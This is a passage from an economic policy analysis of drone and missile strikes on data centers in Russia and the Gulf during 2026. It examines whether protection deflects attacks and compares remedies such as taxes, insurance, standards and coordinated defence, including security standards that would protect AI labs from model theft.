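Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers in the same year. In July, a Russian strike damaged a major data center in Kyiv, and several internet providers had to suspend some or all of their service. In less than a week in October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six Russian data centers owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that two of them shut down completely. The first, in the town of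 Sasovo, reportedly housed two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers.

Many Russians could not send emails, make payments or find their way around by phone. By 23 October, drones had also hit data centers belonging to the bank Sber and the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Experts thought repairs could take months or years. Russia will struggle to replace the American chips in Yandex's supercomputers.

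### Spreading out and digging in

The UAE had planned to put 5 gigawatts of AI computing on one campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Officials began to reconsider soon after the first Iranian attacks. The site's location was not public, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of it and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was a target during the war.

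According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people, the UAE will now probably build a network of data centers around the country. The plans include interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming and probably blast-resistant concrete. Some data centers may go underground, and those with military data may go inside mountains. The first phase, Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster of 1 gigawatt, is likely to stay where it is, with extra protection. G42, which leads the project, says work is going as planned.

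Separate sites are harder to destroy but also harder to defend. Suppose, with invented figures, that the UAE has enough air defences to stop 90% of raids on a single 5-gigawatt campus. If it divides them among five 1-gigawatt sites, they stop only 60% of raids at each. A raid that gets through destroys the whole site, and an attacker with five raids sends one to each of the five sites.

| | One campus | Five sites |
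|---|---|---|
| Average loss from one raid | 0.5 gigawatts | 0.4 gigawatts |
| Average loss from five raids | 2.05 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts |
| Chance that five raids destroy everything | 41% | 1% |

The average loss hardly changes, but the risk of losing everything almost disappears. That matters a great deal to a country that wants to run its government and banks on these computers. An attacker who hopes for one spectacular success also has less reason to attack.

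Distance between sites helps only if the attacker cannot reach them all. AWS divides each region among separate sites so that customers can keep working if one fails. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that this protection is limited when an attack damages several sites in the same region. Copies in another country saved most of the UAE customers. Like backups against ransomware, these copies are hidden from attackers, so they don't divert the next strike to another target.

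Russia has made the owners of its infrastructure responsible for protecting it. In late August, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical facilities whose operators do not protect them well enough, including from drones. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, reports that the rules also affect data centers, especially those serving government agencies and banks. Some operators have begun to shield equipment outside their buildings.

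The decree makes sense if owners would otherwise spend too little on protection. They may, since Yandex, for example, has no reason to count all the losses of people who cannot pay for groceries or call a taxi when its data centers burn. Like the five AI labs, the owners could spend more than is best for them as a group but still less than is best for Russia.

The money may not buy much protection. Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens at other kinds of facilities, but in a leaked document the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that many such defences cannot guarantee safety from explosions or debris. The Yandex strikes came too soon to judge the decree, since few operators could have finished new defences in the roughly six weeks after it was issued.

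### Who pays for the damage and the defences?

Few cost figures are public. Reuters could not establish how the redesign would affect the cost or completion date of the UAE's campus. In Russia, Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the hosting company RUVDS, expects a significant increase in capital spending that will eventually raise prices for customers. Yandex's shares fell about 4% after the second strike, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). AWS has committed to replacing its damaged equipment, but it cannot restore the data its customers lost.

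The Council on Foreign Relations also reports that insurance for data centers in the Gulf is getting more expensive, but doesn't give a price. Suppose a $1 billion data center has a 2% chance of being destroyed each year. An insurer would need to charge at least $20 million a year to cover the risk, or $50 million if the chance rose to 5%. If the owner could halve the 5% risk by spending $15 million a year on protection, it would save $25 million a year on insurance, but only if the insurer charged less for better-protected sites. If the insurer charged every site in the region the same, the owner would have much less reason to pay for protection.

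Governments usually pay for air defence, which raises a different problem. A company that gets free interceptors does not bear the full cost of building in a dangerous place, so it may build more there than if it had to pay for them. But interceptors that protect a data center near Abu Dhabi can also protect people nearby, so it would be wrong to count the whole expense as a cost of AI.

### Did later attacks fall on weaker targets?

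Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers come closest to testing deflection between countries, because the same attacker struck in two countries and then returned.

| | 1 March | Early April | 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | UAE and Bahrain | Bahrain | Bahrain |
| Reported target | Two AWS sites hit directly, one damaged by debris | Batelco site that houses AWS equipment | AWS data infrastructure |
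| Iran's stated reason | Response to American military operations | Threat against American technology companies | Retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear site |
| Evidence | AWS confirmed the damage | Bahrain confirmed a fire at a company after an attack; an unnamed source told the *Financial Times* that AWS suffered damage | Iran's claim only |

The UAE's plans to protect its data centers can't explain why the attacks seemed to move from there to a smaller neighbour in April and July, because those plans were still unfinished in September. The UAE's ordinary air defences were already operating in March, when the two Emirati sites were hit. Iran didn't move on to a smaller company either, since Amazon was the reported target every time.

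Retaliation explains the July strike at least as well. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards called the strike a response to American attacks on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. The article also says that AWS's service status page did not confirm the strike. If Iran's claim to have carried it out is false, the April attack is the only evidence of a shift.

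Even two genuine attacks would prove very little, because if Iran had tossed a coin each time to choose between the UAE and Bahrain, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that both later attacks hit Bahrain. Gonzalez-Navarro, by contrast, had hundreds of car thefts a year to study when he looked for displacement in Mexico.

Reports of damage also leave out attacks that failed. By 10 May, the UAE had shot down more than 2,000 drones and about 550 ballistic missiles, and outsiders cannot tell how many were heading for data centers. Suppose Iran fired at data centers in both countries in April, and the UAE stopped every missile while Bahrain missed one. The damage would appear to have moved to Bahrain even though Iran had not changed its targets. Better protection in the UAE would then have prevented harm there without adding to the danger in Bahrain.

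Iran's political aims also make some targets poor substitutes for others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the news agency Anadolu that Iran wanted to raise the cost of the war for the United States and the Gulf states, and to strike at a symbol of their cooperation (The Express Tribune, 2026). ORF Middle East argues that Iran attacked these data centers because it saw them as extensions of American or Israeli military infrastructure. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts part of the blame on the United States for giving the centers both military and civilian uses.

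An attacker with these motives would gain little from hitting an easier data center that had no connection to the United States, but he could switch to another kind of symbolic target. If the UAE protected its data centers perfectly, Iran might attack an oil terminal or an airport instead, and the protection would look like a success to anyone who counted only strikes on data centers.

The strikes in Russia do not seem aimed at weak targets either. Yandex is the largest company of its kind in Russia, and Ukraine began with the site that reportedly housed most of the company's supercomputers. The next reported targets were Russia's largest bank and one of its main social networks. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, reports that Kyiv described the attacks on Yandex as retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets. The attacks also fit a broader campaign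 against the infrastructure of large Russian businesses.

Location might have mattered too. Much of Russia's data center capacity is around Moscow and St Petersburg, but the three Yandex sites are outside the capital. Ukraine may have avoided Moscow because of its air defences, or it may have chosen the sites with Yandex's most important computers. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how well each of Yandex's six sites was protected and whether drones had tried to reach the other three.

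Ukraine also had enough drones to hit several sites within days, so better protection at Sasovo might have saved it without making Kaluga or Vladimir more likely to be hit. This matches the earlier example of an attacker who can strike both targets.

In March, Kahn (2026) reported Winter-Levy's warning that attacks on data centers would become more common and spread beyond the Middle East. He was right, but it was Ukraine, not Iran, that attacked Yandex in Russia, and it did so for its own reasons. Ukraine may have learned from Iran's example, but defences in the Gulf did not divert its drones to Yandex.

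### Are smaller hosts left more exposed?

Small hosts may still be at risk, even though there has been no clear deflection so far. Data Center Post estimates data center capacity at 50 to 60 megawatts in Manama, Bahrain's capital, and 150 to 200 megawatts in Dubai. A small host has less for an attacker to destroy, but it may have weaker defences.

Suppose an attacker has ten drones and wants to do as much damage as possible. Each drone that gets through does $40 million of damage in a large host country and $10 million in a small one.

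| Drones stopped by the large host | Drones stopped by the small host | Expected damage if he attacks the large host | Expected damage if he attacks the small host | Country he attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $200 million | $50 million | Large |
| 90% | 50% | $40 million | $50 million | Small |
| 90% | 70% | $40 million | $30 million | Large |

As with the two chemical plants, better defences at the large host lower the total expected loss but shift all of the remaining loss to the small one. In this example, the small host can send the attacker back to the large one by stopping more than 60% of the drones, without matching its neighbour's defences.

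Even that may cost a small host too much. If air defences for one site cost $100 million a year, they add $100,000 a year to the cost of each megawatt at a 1-gigawatt campus and $2 million at a 50-megawatt data center. A country with a few small data centers could therefore reasonably decide not to defend them separately, and rely on its general air defences or on help from neighbours. If interceptors are scarce and the large host buys most of them, that could also leave the small host less protected, whether or not the attacker compares the two.

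The UAE is also becoming a more valuable target as it builds more data centers. By Data Center Post's estimates, the Gulf's six main clusters had about 500 to 640 megawatts between them, and the first phase of the UAE's new campus alone is meant to provide 1,000. Better defences may only offset this added value, in which case Iran would have no more reason than before to attack Bahrain instead.

A host's importance to the United States may matter more than its size. Bahrain is small but hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that in late November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American-linked data centers in the Middle East if the United States resumed its strikes. Andreas Krieg, a security researcher at King's College London, thinks the threat was also meant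 to get the governments in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha to urge Washington not to attack. Threatening a small country with little influence in Washington would not serve that purpose well, even if the country had no air defences.

### When investment moves instead

Attacks can also change where companies build. This differs from deflection, which moves an attack between existing targets. If a company cancels a data center in Bahrain and builds it in Spain, Iran has one fewer target within easy reach, and Spain probably doesn't become much more dangerous. If the company moves the project to Saudi Arabia instead, the target and much of the risk move with it. Bahrain loses the investment in both cases, even if nobody attacks the new site.

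Some business has already left the Gulf. AWS customers in the UAE moved their operations to other regions, although AWS did not specify which ones. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or Google can promise Gulf customers that such disruptions will not happen again, and expects the region to remain risky after the war. The Express Tribune cites a *New York Times* report that trillions of dollars of planned investment were in doubt. The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) also describes investment across the Gulf as under threat after the strike Iran claimed in July.

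However, a company that pauses a project in the Gulf may still finish it there once insurance prices fall or a ceasefire begins. The pause would count as a gain for Europe only if the company built there something it had intended for the Gulf. A new data center in Europe is not enough to show this, because it might have gone ahead anyway as demand for AI grows in many countries.

Europe could plausibly gain work that does not depend on location, such as training a model or storing backup copies. Europe is a poorer substitute for other projects, because companies came to the Gulf partly for its plentiful energy and fairly cheap electricity, and the first phase of the UAE campus is meant to serve the country's own government agencies and businesses. The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centers in return for advanced chips, so the United States stands to receive some Gulf money whether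 or not the campus is finished.

Several companies still appear committed to the Gulf. *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉* (Wen, 2026) reports that Microsoft pledged in September to invest more than $10 billion in the Middle East by 2030, after AWS had spent six months trying to repair its sites. OpenAI, a partner in the UAE campus, reported good progress there. Krieg expects Iran's threats to change the cost and location of AI projects, but not to end the Gulf states' ambitions.

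The UAE is keeping the project and changing where its buildings go, which fits Krieg's view better than a prediction of general flight. But pledges are easy to make during a lull in the fighting, and Kommersant's *Иран пригрозил США ударами по дата-центрам в случае новой войны* (2026) dates the last exchange of strikes to early September. Construction over the next few years will be better evidence than announcements made in 2026, especially if it continues after another attack.

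Moving a data center also protects it only while it stays out of range of the attacker's weapons. As early as 2023, some Russian companies were considering a move from the Moscow area to places east of the Ural Mountains, partly because of drones. Since then, Ukraine has greatly expanded its long-range attacks and has struck refineries, factories and warehouses deep inside Russia. A company that paid to move its data out of range of the drones used in 2023 may have to pay for air defences as well.

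## How can defenders avoid a wasteful protection race?

None of the ten embassies could safely stop overspending alone, because the first to dismiss its guard would attract the bomber. To end the race, somebody has to change what each embassy gains from protecting itself, or make the decision for all of them. The remedy also has to suit the attacker, because a measure that reduces spending on protection does harm if defenders are already buying too little.

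### Taxes and subsidies

When visible protection mainly diverts attackers to other targets, a tax on it makes the owner pay for some of the harm to others. Bachrach and colleagues recommend such a tax, and their equations for two firms that each have $1 million to lose show how it would work. The table assumes a 100% tax, so a dollar of protection costs a firm two dollars.

| | No tax | 100% tax |
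|---|---|---|
| Both firms' average spending on protection | $1.33 million | $0.58 million |
| Tax they pay | $0 | $0.58 million |
| Hacker's chance of success | 67% | 83% |
| Expected loss | $0.67 million | $0.83 million |
| Firms' total cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total cost if they get the tax back | $2 million | $1.42 million |

The tax cuts spending on protection by more than half, but the firms still compete until they have nothing left. They benefit only if the government returns the tax revenue to them in equal shares, because refunding what each firm had paid would cancel the tax.

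A tax that is too low may not reduce the number of guards. Each embassy hired a $1 million guard to avoid a $5 million bombing. If a tax raises the price of a guard to $4 million, a guard still costs less than a bombing, so Lou and colleagues' result implies that all ten embassies still hire one and pay the tax.

Hidden protection needs a subsidy instead. In the earlier example, a $100 upgrade that thieves couldn't detect would save each household $132 if every house had it, but only $40 if a household bought it alone. A subsidy of just over $60 would persuade everyone to buy. When the upgrade cost $200 and thieves could easily see it, each household wastefully bought it to save $270. A subsidy would encourage more of this waste, while a tax of just over $70 would prevent it.

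The same security measure may protect against different kinds of attack that call for opposite policies. De Witte and colleagues give two examples. In 2017, the WannaCry virus infected about 200,000 computers whose operators had not installed a software patch, including some at Britain's National Health Service. The hackers who stole emails from America's Democratic National Committee in 2016, by contrast, had chosen their target. A firm that buys better security may be guarding against either kind, so an official can't tell from the purchase whether to tax or subsidise it.

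Governments may also struggle to tell what counts as protection. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, consider direct taxes and subsidies the best approach but often impractical. For example, an employer who checks applicants' backgrounds may be worried about terrorists or about thieves. Lakdawalla and Zanjani suggest that a government could subsidise terrorism insurance instead, because people with cheap insurance tend to spend less on protection. This effect, called moral hazard, is usually a drawback of insurance, but it helps when protection would only move attacks to other people.

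An insurance subsidy discourages spending on protection more if it covers a share of the premium than if it is a flat amount. Suppose guards cost $6,000 a year and cut a building's annual insurance premium from $20,000 to $12,000, so the owner hires them. If the government pays half of every premium, guards save the owner only $4,000, and he does without them. If it pays a flat $5,000 instead, they still save him $8,000, and he hires them. Lakdawalla and Zanjani warn that either kind of subsidy distorts the insurance market, so it can improve matters but cannot produce the best outcome.

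After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government committed more than $250 billion over three years to back terrorism insurance. Some researchers think it did so partly to discourage self-protection, but this is hard to confirm because insurers had also raised their prices steeply, which could also have prompted the government to step in.

### Minimum standards and secrecy

A minimum standard works well against criminals who attack everyone. In Pym and colleagues' example, a small compulsory increase in protection made crime unprofitable. But a minimum standard does little to stop a protection race. If every embassy had to post a guard on at least half of all nights, all ten would still end up posting a guard every night.

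A maximum would help the embassies more. If no embassy could have a guard on more than half of all nights, the embassies would spend $5 million on guards and expect to lose $2.5 million, a total of $7.5 million instead of $10 million. But few governments would want to explain to the victims of a bombing why they had forbidden the embassy to hire more guards.

A minimum standard can also be costly for defenders who face little danger, because it makes them buy the same protection as everyone else. And it strengthens the weakest targets only among those it covers, so attackers who can choose targets outside the rule, such as older houses or companies in another country, may do so.

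Hiding protection from thieves removes the motive for the race. Households would no longer buy the wasteful $200 upgrade, but they wouldn't buy the worthwhile $100 upgrade either, so secrecy works best together with a subsidy or a minimum standard. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because each owner would gain by putting up a sign advertising their protection.

### Sharing the loss

Mutual insurance removes the benefit of diverting an attack while leaving protection visible. Suppose the ten embassies agree to split the cost of any bombing equally. One attack is certain and costs $5 million, so without guards each embassy pays $500,000, whichever one is bombed. An embassy that hired a guard for $1 million would send the bomber elsewhere but still owe its $500,000 share. No embassy therefore has a reason to hire a guard, and each pays half of what it paid in the race.

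The same agreement weakens the reason to buy useful protection. Suppose each embassy could fit shatterproof windows for $200,000, that the bomber couldn't tell which embassies had them, and that they would cut the damage from a bombing to $2 million. An uninsured embassy with a one in ten chance of attack would save $300,000 on average, so it would buy them. With shared losses it would save only $30,000, because the other nine would get the rest of the benefit. No embassy would buy the windows, and each would pay $500,000 on average, compared with $400,000, including the windows, if they all bought them.

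Sharing losses can even leave the group worse off than the race did. If a bombing costs $20 million, guards at all ten embassies are worth their $10 million price, and in the race every embassy hires one. Under the agreement, an embassy that hires a guard still owes $2 million if another embassy is bombed, so it will hire one only if it trusts the other nine to do the same. Without that trust, the group loses $20 million to a bombing instead of spending $10 million on guards.

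*Optimal Liability for Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Talley, 2006) proposes a compulsory fund to avoid a wasteful protection race. All owners of buildings that terrorists might attack would have to pay into it. After an attack, the owner of the building attacked would get back more than it paid if protection mainly diverts attacks, and less if owners tend to neglect their visitors' safety. As with taxes and subsidies, it is hard to know which problem is larger.

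They doubt that courts could arrange such payments, because a judge would have to make an owner pay for being too secure. In 2005, a New York jury instead penalized too little security when it found the Port Authority principally liable for deaths and injuries in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Verdicts like this encourage owners to add protection, even when it only sends terrorists to another building.

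### Paying for foiled attacks

*Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets* (Lee, 2013) proposes a contract that also rewards a target for stopping an attack. In the model, a terrorist decides whether to prepare an attack before he sees how well each target is protected, and later strikes the weakest. The targets want to convince him in advance that he will fail. But he knows they would have little reason to keep paying for protection if he didn't prepare an attack, so their promises to stay protected don't deter him.

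A contract that fixed everyone's level of protection would solve the problem, but Lee expects courts to have trouble measuring how hard a target is to attack. Courts can more easily establish where an attack took place and whether it succeeded, so his contract bases payments on those facts.

Suppose a bombing costs $20 million, and guards on half of all nights at all ten embassies would leave only a 30% chance that anybody attempts one. The embassies then expect to pay $8 million in total, compared with $10 million for guards every night. If they split losses equally, an embassy that cuts its coverage by one percentage point saves $10,000 and expects to pay only $6,000 more, so coverage falls. These payments would prevent that:

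| | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| The embassy under attack | Bears $3.8 million | Receives $1.8 million |
| Each of the other nine | Pays $1.8 million | Pays $200,000 |

When the embassies post guards on half of all nights, an attack costs each of them $1 million on average, wherever it happens, so no embassy gains by diverting the bomber. But an embassy that cuts its coverage by a percentage point becomes the bomber's target and expects to pay $16,800 more, which exceeds the $10,000 it saves on guards.

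Lee identifies several weaknesses. If the police break up a plot early, nobody may be able to prove which target the terrorists had chosen, so the members may not know whom to reward. They can then share only the losses from successful attacks, which ends the race but doesn't give them enough reason to keep up their protection. Every target also has to join, and the contract must punish any member that leaves, because a former member with slightly better protection than the rest would escape both the attacks and the payments.

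A government can make companies or cities take part, but nobody can compel sovereign states. Lee therefore expects such contracts to be hardest to maintain between countries.

### Going after the attacker

Defenders could also try to stop the attacker before he reaches any of them. Suppose detectives could find the bomber threatening the embassies for $2 million. The embassies together spend $10 million on guards, so as a group they would save money by hiring the detectives. But the threat costs each embassy only $1 million, so none will pay for the detectives alone, and each hopes that another will.

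Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, find that governments tend to choose defence over pre-emption (acting against terrorists before they strike), even though pre-emption would leave them collectively better off. A government keeps much of the benefit of its own defences, while destroying a training camp helps every country the terrorists might have attacked.

In *Global terrorism*, Sandler and Siqueira (2006) find that a country spends too much on defence when terrorism threatens only its interests at home, and too little when the threat is global. One likely reason for the underspending is that defences at home also protect foreign visitors and businesses, whose losses the government doesn't fully count. Countries usually do too little pre-emption. If one country acts first and others respond, countries tend to waste less on defence but neglect pre-emption even more.

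Attacking terrorists can also provoke them. In April 1986, American planes, some flying from British bases, bombed Libya. Terrorist attacks on American and British interests then jumped for three months and took about a year to return to their earlier level (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*). If the raid weakened support for terrorism, other countries benefited without facing these reprisals, which gives a government another reason to leave such action to others.

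Countries could share the cost and danger of a joint operation. It may also be cheaper, because military action has large fixed costs. Keohane and Zeckhauser suggest that a dozen bombing runs may cost half as much as several hundred. But the countries would still have to agree on who pays.

### Planning defence together

Defenders who guard the same places can save money by coordinating. *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that amounts to two navies patrolling the same stretch of sea, each choosing half of all days at random. The sea is unguarded on a quarter of days, and on another quarter both navies are there, although one ship would be enough. If they take turns, a ship is always there at no extra cost.

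Navies find it harder to agree when each cares most about a different port. Planners then have to decide which port to leave weakest, and each navy has a reason to exaggerate how much its preferred port matters to it. The planners may respond by protecting that port better, which leads the pirate to attack another navy's port instead.

*Defense coordination in security games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2022) proves that no planning method can use the ships efficiently, leave every defender at least as well off as before, and give each a reason both to tell the truth and to follow the plan. Their earlier paper shows that, with three or more places to protect, telling the truth is always each defender's best choice only if one defender dictates the outcome, and the others may then do worse than they would alone.

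If the planners already know what each defender values, they can find an efficient plan that leaves every defender at least as well off as in the worst outcome the defenders might reach separately. But if the planners can only recommend a plan, some defenders may still gain by ignoring it. Gan and colleagues conclude that voluntary coordination may not be enough.

Smaller alliances may be more realistic. *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games* (Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, 2021) gives an efficient method for finding alliances that no group of defenders would gain by leaving.

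### Security standards for AI labs

A tax on security would be the wrong remedy for AI labs, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a stolen model. Mutual insurance would also be flawed, because it would compensate the lab that lost its model and weaken every lab's incentive to protect its own, without reducing the harm to outsiders.

A minimum standard fits better. If a rule made all five labs in the earlier example buy the second security upgrade, their own costs would rise by $1.3 billion, but expected harm to outsiders would fall by $2 billion. The labs would be unlikely to agree to this voluntarily.

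In late 2026, however, American labs' arrangements are mostly voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September. The commitment focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the US government had also been negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. Release standards would not necessarily protect a model that a lab uses only internally.

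OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs first wanted federal oversight. They now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

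Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, and a government agency supervises it. The plan lacks a similar law, so a lab could refuse to join the new body, or leave when its rules became expensive. Lee identified the same problem with contracts between states.

Other proposals would make security compulsory. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require AI developers and companies that host models to secure the systems they control. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires, with independent examiners to check them. Because the safeguards would depend on the danger, developers of harmless models would not have to pay for the strictest ones.

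Any standard needs the agreement of every lab whose model a thief would accept as a substitute. Meta and xAI signed the September commitment but are not among the three companies planning the standards body. No Chinese developer signed the commitment. An American law could bind all the American labs, but similar rules for Chinese labs would have to come from their own government. Google's argument that security helps society only if others match it would still apply to any comparable model outside the rules.

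Audits could also help thieves if they revealed which lab was weakest. Auditors could avoid this by publishing only whether each lab met the standard. A thief would then learn little about which approved lab to target, and a lab would gain less from being slightly better protected than the rest.

### Money and information for smaller developers

Public money could help a developer that can't afford to meet the standard. Suppose four of the five labs have both upgrades and the fifth has only the first one. The thief chooses the fifth lab, where he has a 30% chance of success. If a government pays $300 million for that lab's second upgrade, his chance falls to 10%, and expected harm to outsiders falls by $2 billion.

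The same grant would achieve almost nothing if another lab remained equally weak, since the thief would go there instead. Governments should therefore check that no other lab is equally weak before making a grant. The grant would also help a private company compete, and other labs might delay their own spending in the hope of getting one.

Sharing information about attacks is cheaper. If one lab discovers how an intruder got in and warns the others, the intruder can't simply use the same method on the next lab. The warning therefore reduces deflection as well as the original danger. But a lab that reports a break-in risks embarrassment and gets little in return. Labs might report break-ins more readily if a trusted organisation removed their names before passing the reports on. Governments would have to take part too, since they may know of attacks that never became public.

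### Air defence across borders

Host countries would lose little by sharing radar warnings, because several countries can use the same warning, but lending interceptor missiles leaves the lender with fewer. In the earlier example of a large host that stops 90% of drones and a small neighbour that stops 50%, lending a few interceptors could still help the neighbour more than it hurts the lender, because the neighbour has fewer sites to cover.

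| | Drones stopped by the large host | Drones stopped by the small host | Expected damage at the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 90% | 50% | $50 million, small host |
| A small loan | 89% | 55% | $45 million, small host |
| A loan twice as large | 88% | 60% | $48 million, large host |

The small loan helps the neighbour without harming the lender, because the attacker still prefers to attack the neighbour. A loan twice that size makes the lender the target. A single government in charge of both countries would transfer an amount close to the small loan, but a cautious lender may lend less if it is unsure how the attacker values each country.

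The UAE's plan to spread out its data centers and give them interceptors covers only its own territory. To extend protection to Bahrain, the two governments would have to agree on who gets interceptors when both are under attack, and on what the lender receives in return. This agreement would be hardest to keep during a war, when each country most needs its own interceptors.
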